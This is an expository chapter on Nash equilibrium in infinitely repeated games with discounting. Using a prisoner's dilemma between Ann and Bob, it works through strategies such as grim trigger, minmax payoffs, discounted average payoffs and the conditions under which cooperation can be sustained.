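# Nash Equilibrium in Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting

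## The repeated game and its strategies

An infinitely repeated game models a situation that the same players face again and again, with no final period. In every period they choose among the same actions, and each player's choice can depend on what everyone has done so far. In *A Course in Game Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) present it as a way to study the logic of long-term interaction and explain phenomena such as cooperation, revenge and threats.

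In an infinitely repeated game with discounting, a payoff counts for less the later it comes. A Nash equilibrium of such a game is a set of complete plans, one per player, such that no player can raise their own payoff by switching to another plan while the others keep theirs. This definition depends on exactly what counts as a complete plan.

### The stage game

The stage game is the one-period game that the players play in every period. It consists of the players, each player's available actions, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The example throughout is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects held separately. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither confessed than if both did. Here the players are Ann and Bob, who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D).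 The payoffs come from *Notes for Economics 200c* (Ali 2011), which uses them for a game of effort and shirking. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| Ann defects | 4, −1 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium of the stage game is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the others' actions. If both players cooperate, Ann can raise her payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. If only one defects, the cooperator can raise their payoff from −1 to 1 by also defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to −1. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of the four action combinations.

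Letting the players randomize between the two actions adds no further equilibrium. Ann gets 1 more from defecting than from cooperating if Bob cooperates, and 2 more if he defects, so putting any probability on cooperation lowers her expected payoff, whatever she expects him to do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Both players would still prefer 3 each to 1 each. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* uses the term "social dilemma" for games like this one, whose only equilibrium gives the players less in total than they could have had.

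### Histories, strategies and paths

In the repeated game, Ann and Bob choose actions in period 0, see what both of them did, choose again in period 1, and so on forever. We assume that everyone observes all past actions. *Sequential Games* (2026), a textbook treatment of games with observed actions, points out that this requires players to remember the whole record and know that the others remember it too, unless the rules provide a record, such as the running list of moves in a chess competition.

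A history is the record of all players' actions in the periods so far. Before period 0 there is only one, the empty history. After one period there are four: CC, CD, DC and DD, with Ann's action first. Each of these can continue in four ways, so there are 16 histories after two periods, more than a million after ten, and 4ᵗ after t periods.

A strategy is a complete plan that names an action, or a lottery over actions, after every possible history, including histories that the strategy itself rules out. If Ann's strategy starts with cooperation, it must still specify what she does in period 1 after defecting in period 0. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* has an exercise on this point, using a two-period game with actions S and C. The row player's list of instructions opens with C and has no entry for the history in which the row player opened with S and the column player with C. The chapter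 marks the list as invalid because of this gap, even though the row player could never reach that history by following the list.

A player's strategy specifies what she does even after she has departed from it. Osborne and Rubinstein concede that this differs from what people would naturally call a plan of action. They suggest reading the extra instructions as beliefs. What Ann's strategy prescribes after her own departure is what Bob expects her to do in that event, and Bob needs some such expectation to decide how to respond. On this reading, Ann does not simply choose her strategy, because she does not choose Bob's beliefs. With three or more players, the reading also assumes that all the others expect the same thing of her. For Nash equilibrium alone, theorists could drop the extra instructions without losing anything, but they keep them because subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the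 plans to be optimal after every history.

The number of strategies grows much faster than the number of histories. Suppose the game lasts two periods. Ann acts at five histories, the empty one and the four that can follow period 0, and has two actions at each, so she has 2⁵ = 32 strategies. *Quantum repeated games revisited* (2011) gives the same count. With three periods she acts at 21 histories and has 2,097,152 strategies. With four periods she acts at 85 histories and has about 3.9 × 10²⁵ strategies. In the infinitely repeated game, no infinite list could contain all her strategies.

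Many of these strategies differ only in instructions that never affect play. In the two-period game, Ann's first action rules out two of the four possible first-period histories, so her instructions for those two are never used, whatever Bob does. *Sequential Games* calls two strategies behaviourally equivalent if they allow the same histories and prescribe the same actions at all of them. By this definition, Ann's 32 strategies form eight groups of four, one for each combination of a first action and a reply to each of Bob's two possible first actions.

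A strategy profile is a list of strategies, one for each player. It determines the path of play, which is the sequence of actions that results when everyone follows the profile. The strategies prescribe a pair of actions at the empty history. That pair becomes the first entry of the history, the strategies prescribe another pair at the new history, and so on. Histories that occur in this process are on the path, and all others are off it. The two-period game has 32 × 32 = 1,024 profiles of such strategies but only 16 paths, so very different profiles can produce the same path.

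The strategies in these counts are all pure, so each specifies a single action after every history. Players can also randomise. A behaviour strategy specifies a lottery over actions after each history, while a mixed strategy is a single lottery over pure strategies, held before play starts. When players randomise, a profile yields a probability distribution over paths instead of a single path. Slantchev (2004) notes in *Game Theory* that players see only the action a lottery produced, not its probabilities, so no strategy can respond to the probabilities themselves.

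### Four strategies for the prisoner's dilemma

An infinitely repeated game has infinitely many histories, so theorists describe a strategy by a rule that covers them all rather than by a separate instruction for each. The later sections use four rules from Slantchev's longer list.

- Always defect: defect after every history.
- Tit-for-tat: cooperate in period 0. In every later period, take the action that the opponent took in the period before.
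- Grim trigger: cooperate in period 0, and keep cooperating as long as both players have cooperated in every earlier period. After any history that contains a defection by anyone, including oneself, defect.
- Naive grim trigger: cooperate in period 0, and keep cooperating as long as the opponent has cooperated in every earlier period. After any history that contains a defection by the opponent, defect. One's own past defections make no difference.

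The table applies each rule to a few histories. In each pair of letters the player's own action comes first and the opponent's second.

| History | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Naive grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | D | C | C | C |
| CC | D | C | C | C |
| CD | D | D | D | D |
| DC | D | C | D | C |
| DD | D | D | D | D |
| CD, then DC | D | C | D | D |

Tit-for-tat and naive grim trigger prescribe the same action after every one-period history. They differ in the last row, where the opponent defected once and has since cooperated. A player following tit-for-tat returns to cooperation, but one following naive grim trigger defects forever.

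Grim trigger and naive grim trigger prescribe different actions after the history DC, in which the player has defected against a cooperating opponent. A player following either strategy never reaches this history, because both prescribe cooperation until the opponent defects. After the opponent defects, both prescribe permanent defection. The two strategies are therefore behaviourally equivalent, and an opponent could not tell from the play which one a player was following. The distinction matters for subgame-perfect equilibrium, but not for the Nash condition.

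Different strategies can also produce the same path of play. If Ann and Bob each follow tit-for-tat, grim trigger or naive grim trigger, in any combination, both cooperate forever. If Bob always defects and Ann follows any of the three, the path is CD in period 0 and DD from then on. The three strategies differ only in what they prescribe after events that do not happen on these paths.

Osborne and Rubinstein also write such rules as machines. A machine has a set of states, an action for each state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the actions just taken. Grim trigger needs two states. The machine starts in the cooperative state, moves to the defecting state after any outcome except mutual cooperation, and stays there. Always defect needs only one state. Most strategies need infinitely many states, because there are uncountably many strategies but only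 countably many machines with finitely many states.

### The minmax payoff

Grim trigger is a threat, and the force of a threat depends on how badly the others can hurt a player who sees it coming. The minmax payoff measures this. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, describes it as the lowest payoff to which the opponents can hold a player who anticipates their actions. As a formula,

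minmax payoff of player i = min over the others' actions of [ max over i's own actions of i's stage payoff ].

The inner maximum is the player's payoff from a best response to a given punishment, and the outer minimum is the lowest such payoff across all punishments.

Ann's best response is to defect whatever Bob does. Defecting gives her 4 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects. Her minmax payoff is the smaller of these, 1, and by symmetry Bob's is also 1. The −1 in the table doesn't affect this, because Ann gets it only when she doesn't play her best response.

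Ali also defines a version in which the punishers may randomise, but the result here is the same. If Bob cooperates with probability q, Ann gets 1 + 3q by defecting and 4q − 1 by cooperating. Defecting is always better, by 2 − q, and Bob holds her payoff lowest by setting q to zero, which gives 1 again. In some other games, randomising makes a punishment harsher. In matching pennies, two people each choose heads or tails, and the first wins a dollar from the second if the choices match and loses a dollar if they differ. If the second player must settle on one side, the first matches it and gets 1, but if the second tosses a fair coin, the first has an expected payoff of 0 whatever he chooses.

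In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst Bob can do to Ann is defect, which is also what he does in the stage-game equilibrium. Each player's stage-game equilibrium payoff is therefore also their minmax payoff, which is why the players cannot sustain cooperation in a Nash equilibrium when they know which period is the last. In the repeated game, no player can receive less than their minmax payoff in a Nash equilibrium.

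### What a known last period does

Suppose Ann and Bob know when the game will end. In the last period, no one can punish a defection later, so both defect. In the period before, both expect defection next whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so they defect from the start, a result theorists call unravelling.

The argument needs care for Nash equilibrium, which constrains behaviour only on the path. Suppose somebody cooperates on the path of a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, and let Ann be someone who cooperates in the last period in which this happens. By defecting in that period, she gains 1 if Bob cooperates and 2 if he defects. In every later period the path would have given her 1, the payoff from mutual defection, and she can still secure at least 1 by defecting, however Bob reacts. She therefore gains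 by deviating, so the profile was not an equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein prove more generally that if every Nash equilibrium of the stage game gives all players exactly their minmax payoffs, then every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game consists of a stage-game equilibrium in every period.

Every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game has both players defecting at every stage, but more than one strategy profile produces this path. *Quantum repeated games revisited* therefore slightly overstates the result when it calls defection at every stage the unique Nash equilibrium. In the two-period game, each player's strategy includes two instructions for what to do after cooperating in the first period, one for each opening move by the opponent. Each player can set these two instructions in any of four ways without giving the other a reason to deviate, so at least 16 profiles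 are equilibria.

Players can sustain cooperation in some games even when they know which period is the last. Osborne and Rubinstein add a third action, E, to a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1. If both players choose E, they get ½ each, and if only one does, both get 0. The stage game then has two equilibria, mutual defection and the worse one in which both choose E, so the players can make the choice between them depend on past play. They cooperate until the last three periods, when they both defect. If anyone defects earlier, both switch to E for the rest of the game. An early defector gains 1 immediately but loses at least 1.5 later.

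The proof that cooperation unravels in a finitely repeated game relies on there being a last period in which somebody cooperates. When the game has no last period, players can cooperate forever, and the proof does not apply to such a path. It still rules out paths on which the players cooperate for a while and then stop for good. But if cooperation never ends, the other player always has later periods in which to respond to a defection.

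Real interactions end, and Osborne and Rubinstein disagree in *A Course in Game Theory* about when an infinite game is still a suitable model. They agree that an infinite horizon suits players who believe after each period that another will come, and a finite one suits players who clearly perceive a final period. Rubinstein would model even a laboratory experiment with twenty announced rounds as an infinite game, because the subjects probably ignore the end until it is close. Osborne replies that so many outcomes are consistent with equilibrium in the infinite game that agreement with one of them is uninteresting, and that the infinite game gives no insight into how behaviour varies with the payoffs or the number of rounds. His objection is hard to dismiss if the aim is to predict behaviour, but the infinite game can still describe which arrangements could last.

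Total payoffs are not a useful way to compare strategies in an infinitely repeated game, because a payoff of 3 in every period and a payoff of 1 in every period both add up to infinity.

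## The discounted average payoff

Discounting gives later payoffs less weight, which makes infinite streams of payoffs comparable. A player with discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the payoff of period t by δᵗ. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 counts as 3 in period 0, 2.7 in period 1 and 2.43 in period 2. The weights shrink fast enough that the weighted payoffs have a finite sum.

Slantchev gives a short derivation of the total for a constant stream. Let z = 1 + δ + δ² + …. Multiplying z by δ gives the same sum without its first term, so δz = z − 1 and z = 1/(1−δ). A payoff of c in every period therefore adds up to c/(1−δ). With δ = 0.9, mutual cooperation forever gives Ann a total of 30, which is awkward to compare with the payoffs in the stage game. Theorists therefore multiply the sum by 1−δ and call the result the discounted average payoff:

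U = (1−δ) · Σ δᵗ u(aᵗ), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here aᵗ is the combination of actions in period t and u(aᵗ) is the player's stage payoff from it. If the players randomise, U is the expected value of this expression. A constant stream of c is now worth c, so mutual cooperation forever is worth 3 and mutual defection forever is worth 1. The factor 1−δ is the same for every stream, so it does not change which of two streams a player prefers.

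Suppose Bob follows grim trigger and Ann defects from the start. She gets 4 in period 0 and 1 in every later period. The first payoff has weight 1−δ and all the later ones together have weight δ, so the stream is worth 4(1−δ) + δ = 4 − 3δ. If Ann is patient, with δ = 0.9, this is 1.3, far less than the 3 she would get from cooperating, but if she is impatient, with δ = 0.2, it is 3.4.

Adding payoffs across periods also makes their exact sizes matter. Raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 4 to 8 would leave mutual defection as the only equilibrium of the one-period game, but it can change how a player ranks two paths in the repeated game. *ECO2030* (Osborne, 2018), a set of lecture slides, shows this for a similar prisoner's dilemma. Compare two periods of mutual cooperation with two periods in which Bob exploits Ann and then Ann exploits Bob. With the original payoffs,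 Ann compares 3 + 3δ with −1 + 4δ and always prefers cooperation. With 8 in place of 4, she prefers taking turns if δ is above 0.8. Only multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, is sure to preserve the player's preferences in the repeated game.

### Payoff now and payoff later

Taking the first term out of the sum leaves δ times the same formula started one period later. This gives a recursion:

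U = (1−δ) · payoff now + δ · continuation payoff.

The continuation payoff is the discounted average payoff from the next period onward, in the same units as the stage payoffs. In Ann's deviation above, the current payoff is 4 and the continuation payoff is 1, so her discounted average payoff is again 4 − 3δ.

The recursion reduces a choice about an infinite future to a comparison of two numbers. An action that raises the payoff by g today and lowers it by ℓ in every later period is worth taking only if (1−δ)g is greater than δℓ. A permanent loss of 1 per period outweighs any single gain below 9 when δ = 0.9, but only gains below 1 when δ = 0.5.

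The recursion also gives the value of streams that repeat. Suppose Ann and Bob take turns exploiting each other, so that Ann gets 4, −1, 4, −1 and so on. Let V be the value of this stream when she is about to get 4, and W its value when she is about to get −1. Then V = 4(1−δ) + δW and W = −(1−δ) + δV. Solving these gives V = (4−δ)/(1+δ) and W = (4δ−1)/(1+δ). With δ = 0.9, these are about 1.63 and 1.37, so getting the 4 first is worth about a quarter of a point. As δ approaches 1, both values approach 1.5, the plain average of 4 and −1.

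### Two readings of the discount factor

The discount factor δ usually represents time preference. Ann would rather have a payoff now than later, perhaps because she could invest it. If the interest rate is r per period, her discount factor is δ = 1/(1+r).

On the other reading, δ is the probability that the game continues after each period rather than stopping for good. The players reach period t with probability δᵗ, so Ann's expected total payoff is the discounted sum even if she doesn't care when payoffs arrive. The expected number of periods is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ), which is 10 for δ = 0.9 and 2 for δ = 0.5. The discounted average payoff is then the expected total payoff divided by the expected number of periods. Both readings can apply at once. If play continues with probability 0.95 and Ann values a payoff next period at 0.95 of the same payoff now, her δ is 0.95 × 0.95, or about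 0.9.

Both readings date from the beginning of the theory. Osborne quotes a January 1950 comment by John Nash on an experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Nash wrote that two players' naive grim trigger strategies form an equilibrium if the game has an "indeterminate stop point", or if it goes on forever with "interest on utility".

A game that continues with probability δ almost surely ends, but the players never know in advance which period will be the last. With δ = 0.9, at the start of every period they reach, they expect to play ten periods, counting that one. This depends on the probability staying constant. In his debate with Rubinstein about infinite horizons, Osborne points out that if discount factors decline toward zero over time, even without reaching it, the equilibrium outcomes resemble those of a finitely repeated game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the future eventually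 counts for so little that no punishment can offset the gain from defecting. Both players defect from then on and, by backward induction, in every earlier period too.

### Continuity at infinity

The periods from T onward have a combined weight of δᵀ in the discounted average, so if two streams agree in every period before T, their values differ by at most δᵀ times the gap between the player's highest and lowest stage payoffs. Game theorists call this property continuity at infinity. Ann's stage payoffs range from −1 to 4, a gap of 5. With δ = 0.9, everything from period 10 onward can change her payoff by at most 1.74. From period 50 onward the bound is 0.026, and from period 100 onward it is about 0.0001.

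If a change of strategy raises Ann's payoff, some change confined to a finite number of periods also raises it, because later periods can account for only a small part of the gain. The proof that one-shot deviations suffice to test for subgame-perfect equilibrium relies on this fact.

Continuity at infinity also connects infinite games to long finite ones. Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games*, show that subgame-perfect equilibria of infinite games are limits of approximate equilibria of the same games cut off after finitely many periods. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating, and ε shrinks to zero as the cut-off moves later. If Ann and Bob play grim trigger for exactly 100 periods with δ = 0.9, the best deviation is to defect in the last period, which raises the discounted average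 by about three millionths. Nash had already called his strategies "very nearly at equilibrium" in a game of 100 periods.

### Payoffs without discounting

Some theorists evaluate streams without discounting. Under the limit of averages, a player cares only about the average payoff over the first T periods as T grows without bound. Because some streams have averages that never converge, Osborne and Rubinstein's chapter *Repeated Games* defines the criterion by comparing streams. A player prefers one stream to another if its average lead eventually stays above some fixed positive amount. Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion* (1979) applies a different criterion to repeated games, under which the lead in the running total must eventually stay above a fixed positive amount. The table shows which stream a player prefers in three of Osborne and Rubinstein's comparisons.

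| First stream | Second stream | Discounting | Limit of averages | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0, 0, … | 0, 0, 0, … | First | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| −1, 2, 0, 0, … | 0, 0, 0, … | First if δ > ½ | Indifferent | First |
| M zeros, then 1 forever | 1, 0, 0, … | Second if M is large enough | First | First |

In the last row, a player with δ = 0.9 prefers a single payoff of 1 now to an endless stream of 1s that starts 22 or more periods later. A player who does not discount prefers the stream however long the wait.

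Under the limit of averages, a finite run of gains or losses makes no difference. Suppose Ann gets −1 for a thousand periods and 3 forever after. Her average payoff is 2.996 over the first million periods and approaches 3 as the number of periods grows, so she is indifferent between this stream and 3 from the start. With δ = 0.9, the discounted average of the same stream is almost exactly −1. With δ = 0.9999, it is still only about 2.62. Osborne and Rubinstein concede that this indifference may seem strange, but suggest that it suits decision makers who care overwhelmingly about the long run, as in nationalist struggles.

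Players who care only about the limit of averages can therefore carry out a punishment of any finite length without lowering their own payoffs. A single deviation does not raise the deviator's payoff either, so punishments matter only against a player who deviates repeatedly, and they can be made long enough to cancel the gain from each deviation. With discounting, carrying out a punishment lowers the punisher's payoff, and arbitrarily long punishments are not arbitrarily severe, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*.

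Some strategy profiles become Nash equilibria only when discounting is dropped. Suppose Ann always cooperates on the path while Bob alternates between cooperating and defecting, and any deviation leads to mutual defection forever. Ann gets 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, which averages 1. Under the limit of averages, she cannot gain by deviating, because mutual defection also gives her an average of 1, and Bob would lower his average from 3.5 to 1. With discounting, the profile is not an equilibrium for any δ. When Bob is about to defect, Ann's continuation payoff is (3δ−1)/(1+δ), which is always less than the 1 she can secure by defecting forever. The profile also fails under overtaking, because if Ann defects when Bob is due to cooperate, her running total stays 1 or 3 above what it would have been. Fudenberg and Maskin explain that the limit of averages allows more equilibria than overtaking because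 a deviator must gain in infinitely many periods to be strictly better off.

Other equilibria disappear when δ is high. Suppose Ann always defects. Bob defects in period 0 and keeps defecting, unless Ann cooperated in period 0, in which case he cooperates forever. Both then defect in every period, and Bob has no better reply to Ann. But Ann could cooperate in period 0, getting −1, and then defect while Bob cooperates, getting 4 in every later period. Her discounted average payoff would be 5δ − 1, which is greater than the 1 she gets by always defecting if δ is above 0.4. The profile is therefore an equilibrium only if δ is at most 0.4, and it is not an equilibrium under either undiscounted criterion.

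Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, keep discounting but object to results that depend on everyone knowing the exact discount factor. People are often unsure how long an interaction will last, and if a player represents a country or a firm, its members may differ in patience. They therefore study strategy profiles that are optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor. Grim trigger meets this requirement in the prisoner's dilemma, but some punishments that require the punishers to randomise do not. A punisher will randomise only between actions that are equally good overall, so if the actions have different stage payoffs, later play must offset the difference, and the size of the offset depends on δ.

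### Players with different discount factors

If Ann and Bob have the same δ, each period has the same weight in Ann's average as in Bob's. Their pair of discounted averages is therefore a weighted average of the payoff pairs in the stage game, and the set of all such weighted averages is the stage game's feasible set. Sorin (1986) proves in *On Repeated Games with Complete Information* that two players can reach every point in this set if δ is at least ½.

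Below that level, more patience can make a payoff pair unattainable. Sorin's example is a game with one outcome that pays (1, 0), another that pays (0, 1), and two that pay (0, 0). With δ = ⅛, the players reach (⅞, ⅛) by playing the first outcome once and the second forever after. With δ = ¼, the first period has a weight of ¾, so the first player still needs ⅛ from later periods, which is half of their total weight of ¼. No sequence of outcomes gives the first player exactly half, because the next period alone has ¾ of the remaining weight.

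With unequal discount factors, the players can trade payoffs over time and reach averages outside the feasible set, as Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, show. Suppose Ann's δ is 0.3 and Bob's is 0.9. Periods 0 and 1 make up 0.91 of the total weight for Ann but only 0.19 for Bob. Let Ann exploit Bob in those two periods, and let Bob exploit Ann forever after:

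- Ann's average is 0.91 × 4 + 0.09 × (−1) = 3.55.
- Bob's average is 0.19 × (−1) + 0.81 × 4 = 3.05.

Both players do better than the 3 they would get from permanent cooperation. Their averages add up to 6.6, although no outcome of the stage game gives them more than 6 in total.

Ann would not keep to this plan, however. From period 2 onward she is supposed to accept −1 forever, when she could secure 1 by defecting. Making both players more patient would not help, because her continuation payoff is −1 whatever her discount factor. Lehrer and Pauzner find many such trades, which give each player more than the minmax payoff, measured from the start of the game, but which no equilibrium sustains, however patient the players are.

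Trades can be equilibria if neither player ever gains by backing out. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) tested this in a laboratory with 204 participants in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*. In their stage game, the players get 6 and 1 if they coordinate on one outcome, 1 and 6 if they coordinate on the other, and nothing otherwise. Both coordinated outcomes are stage-game equilibria, so no one gains by departing from an agreed sequence of them. The experimenters created different discount factors by giving the players different chances of continuing after each round.

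With chances of 30% and 90%, the highest total comes from giving the impatient player 6 in the first two rounds and the patient player 6 from then on. Their averages are 5.55 and 5.05, which add up to 10.6, while the two payoffs in the stage game never add up to more than 7. Nearly all games followed this kind of trade, with the impatient player getting the high payoff for the first two or three rounds and the patient player getting it afterwards. With chances of 30% and 40%, most pairs took turns instead, though a substantial share made the trade. The pairs could discuss a joint plan before each game, which probably made such trades easier to arrange.

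## The unilateral-deviation condition

The discounted average gives each player a single number for any strategy profile, and the Nash condition compares these numbers. Let σ be a strategy profile, σᵢ player i's strategy in it, and σ₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone else. Uᵢ(σ) is player i's discounted average payoff when all players follow σ. The profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

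Uᵢ(σ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

The left side is player i's payoff from following the profile. The right side is the payoff from switching to σ′ᵢ while the others keep their strategies. Ali and the lecture slides *Dynamic Games of Complete Information* define the equilibrium of a repeated game this way. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) had stated the same condition for finite games: each player's strategy maximises his payoff "if the strategies of the others are held fixed".

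### The parts of the condition

The inequality has to hold for every player. Suppose δ = 0.2, Ann follows grim trigger and Bob always defects. Bob's discounted average is 3.4, and no other strategy would give him more. Ann gets −1 in the first period and 1 in every later period, an average of −0.6, but always defecting would give her 1. Her gain from deviating is enough to rule out the profile as a Nash equilibrium.

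When Ann considers a deviation, Bob's strategy stays fixed, but his actions may change because his strategy specifies a response to anything she might do. If both follow grim trigger, Bob cooperates in every period. If Ann took those actions as given, she would expect 4 in every period from defecting. She would actually get 4 once and at most 1 in each later period, because Bob's strategy is to defect after she does. If the definition fixed actions instead of strategies, a deviation could have no later consequences, and the players could only play a stage-game equilibrium in each period.

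A player can deviate to any of her other strategies. A deviation can change her actions in one period, in several or, as Ali notes, in infinitely many, and checking the changes one at a time can miss a profitable combination. Suppose Ann always defects. Bob defects in periods 0 and 1. From period 2 he cooperates forever if Ann cooperated in both periods, and otherwise he defects forever. If Ann cooperates in just one period, she loses 2 and gains nothing later. If she cooperates in both periods 0 and 1, she gets −1 twice and then 4 forever, an average of 5δ² − 1. With δ = 0.9 this is 3.05, compared with the 1 she gets by always defecting.

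Ann could also switch to a lottery over pure strategies. Her payoff would then be an average of the payoffs from those strategies, and an average cannot exceed all of its terms. If no pure strategy gives her more than σᵢ does, no lottery will either, so it is enough to check the pure strategies.

Because the inequality is weak, a profile can be an equilibrium even when a player has other strategies that are just as good. In a repeated game, a player with a pure strategy always has such alternatives, because she can change instructions she never uses.

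### Three profiles in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose first that both players cooperate after every history. Each gets 3 in every period. If Ann switches to always defecting, Bob goes on cooperating and she gets 4 in every period. Even a single defection in period 0 would give her an average discounted payoff of 4(1−δ) + 3δ = 4 − δ, which is more than 3. Because Bob never punishes defection, the profile is not an equilibrium for any δ.

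If both players always defect, each gets 1. Ann cannot influence Bob's later actions, so a deviation changes her payoff only in periods when she cooperates, where she gets −1 instead of 1. If those periods have a combined weight of w in her discounted average, her payoff is 1 − 2w. This is never more than 1, so the profile is an equilibrium for every δ.

When both players follow grim trigger, each gets 3, and Bob cooperates until Ann defects. A deviation can therefore change the path only if she defects at some point. Let k be the first period in which she does. She gets 3 in every period before k and 4 in period k. From then on Bob defects, so she gets at most 1 per period, which she secures by defecting too. Her best payoff from a deviation that starts in period k is

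3(1−δᵏ) + 4(1−δ)δᵏ + δᵏ⁺¹ = 3 + δᵏ(1 − 3δ).

This is more than 3 when 1 − 3δ is positive. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when δ ≥ 1/3. At δ = 1/3 Ann is indifferent, so the weak inequality still holds. The period in which she first defects affects the size of her gain or loss but not its sign. With δ = 0.2, she gains 0.4 by defecting at once and 0.08 by defecting one period later.

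Slantchev does the same calculation for a prisoner's dilemma with other payoffs and gets a threshold of 1/2. *Dynamic Games of Complete Information* gives a general formula for strategies that switch permanently to a stage-game equilibrium after any departure from an agreed outcome. For each player, δ must be at least

(best deviation payoff − agreed payoff) / (best deviation payoff − punishment payoff).

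The numerator is the one-period gain from deviating. The denominator is that gain plus the amount the player loses in each later period. For Ann and Bob, the formula gives (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

The slides also apply it to two firms that want to keep prices high but cannot legally sign a contract to do so. The price is 100 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. In the stage-game equilibrium, each firm produces 30 units and earns 900. If both produce 22.5 units, each earns 1,012.5, but either firm could earn about 1,139 by raising only its own output to 33.75.

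| Game | Agreed payoff | Best deviation payoff | Punishment payoff | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Slantchev's prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The slides' prisoner's dilemma | −1 | 0 | −5 | 0.2 |
| The two firms | 1,012.5 | 1,139 | 900 | 0.529 |

The firms need the most patience because their punishment is mild relative to the gain from cheating. A firm that cheats gains about 127 once and then loses 112.5 per period. In the slides' prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats gains 1 once and then loses 4 per period.

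### Optimality on the path

The Nash condition compares payoffs from the start of the game, but it also constrains later play. A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each player's continuation strategy is a best response to the others' after every history that occurs with positive probability under the profile.

Half of this is immediate. The empty history always occurs, and optimality after the empty history is the Nash condition itself.

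For the other half, suppose that some history h of t periods occurs with probability p > 0, and that after h player i could raise her continuation payoff by g > 0 with a different plan. Let her adopt that plan if h occurs and follow σᵢ otherwise. She behaves as before in the first t periods, so h still has probability p and her payoffs in those periods do not change. Her later payoffs change only if h occurs, in which case her continuation payoff rises by g. Periods from t onward have total weight δᵗ in her discounted average, so her payoff from the start rises by pδᵗg > 0, and σ is not a Nash equilibrium.

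If h has probability zero, the same change does not affect her payoff, so the Nash condition does not rule out the inferior plan. Slantchev's proof that cooperation unravels in a finite game therefore establishes last-period defection only for histories with positive probability.

A player's plan for histories off the path can still matter, because it can deter another player from deviating. The table shows what the Nash condition requires of Ann's and Bob's instructions from period 1 onward in any pure-strategy profile where both cooperate in period 0.

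| Actions in period 0 | Ann's instructions | Bob's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| CC | Optimal on the path, and deter Bob's later deviations | Optimal on the path, and deter Ann's later deviations |
| DC | No requirement | Make Ann's defection unprofitable |
| CD | Make Bob's defection unprofitable | No requirement |
| DD | No requirement | No requirement |

After DC, Ann has defected alone, and Bob's response must be harsh enough to make her defection unprofitable. If the path gives her 3 and δ = 0.9, his response must hold her continuation payoff to at most 2.89. The response doesn't have to be good for Bob. Ann's own plan after DC doesn't matter, because the condition already covers every way she could continue. Neither player can bring about DD alone, so the condition places no requirement on either player's plan after it.

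In an example from the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a chain store plans to fight every rival that enters one of its markets, and its rivals plan never to enter, so the store never has to fight. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, although the store would do better to accommodate a rival that did enter. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules them out because it also requires strategies to be optimal after histories that are never reached.

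When players randomise, more histories have positive probability, so the Nash condition constrains more of each player's strategy. If every player gives every action positive probability after every history, no history is off the equilibrium path, and each player's strategy must be optimal after every history.

The gain pδᵗg from correcting a plan can be very small when the history is unlikely or far in the future, but the Nash condition rules out any positive gain. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can raise their discounted average payoff by more than ε by deviating alone. Setting ε = 0 gives the Nash condition. When δ = 0.33, just below the threshold, grim trigger is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01.

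### Existence

Every infinitely repeated game with a finite stage game has a Nash equilibrium. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. His theorem covers the stage game but does not directly cover the repeated game, which has infinitely many strategies.

Nash's 1951 proof defines a rule for adjusting the players' lotteries. Each player compares the payoff from each pure strategy with her current expected payoff, adds weight to the strategies that would do better, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Suppose Ann and Bob each cooperate with probability ½ in the stage game. Ann's expected payoff is 1.75, and defecting for certain would give her 2.5, a gain of 0.75. The rule changes her probability of defecting from 0.5 to (0.5 + 0.75)/(1 + 0.75), or about 0.71.

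The adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination of lotteries unchanged. In any such combination, each player uses at least one pure strategy that does no better than her current average. The rule adds nothing to this strategy's weight, so if any other strategy offered her a gain, rescaling would reduce the weight. Since the weight stays the same, no player can gain by switching.

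Suppose the players use a stage-game equilibrium in every period, whatever has happened before. A deviation by one player cannot change how the others play later, and she is already playing a best response in each period. No deviation can therefore raise her payoff, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium for every δ. The same argument applies after every history, so the profile is also subgame-perfect, as Ali notes. For Ann and Bob, this means that both always defect. In repeated matching pennies, both players toss a fair coin in every period.

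### What the condition leaves out

The condition covers only deviations by a single player. If both players always defect, neither gains by switching alone, although both would gain by switching together to grim trigger. Nash intended this restriction. In his theory, players choose their strategies independently and do not communicate or form coalitions. For players who can negotiate, he proposed treating the steps of negotiation as moves in a larger game and applying the same condition there.

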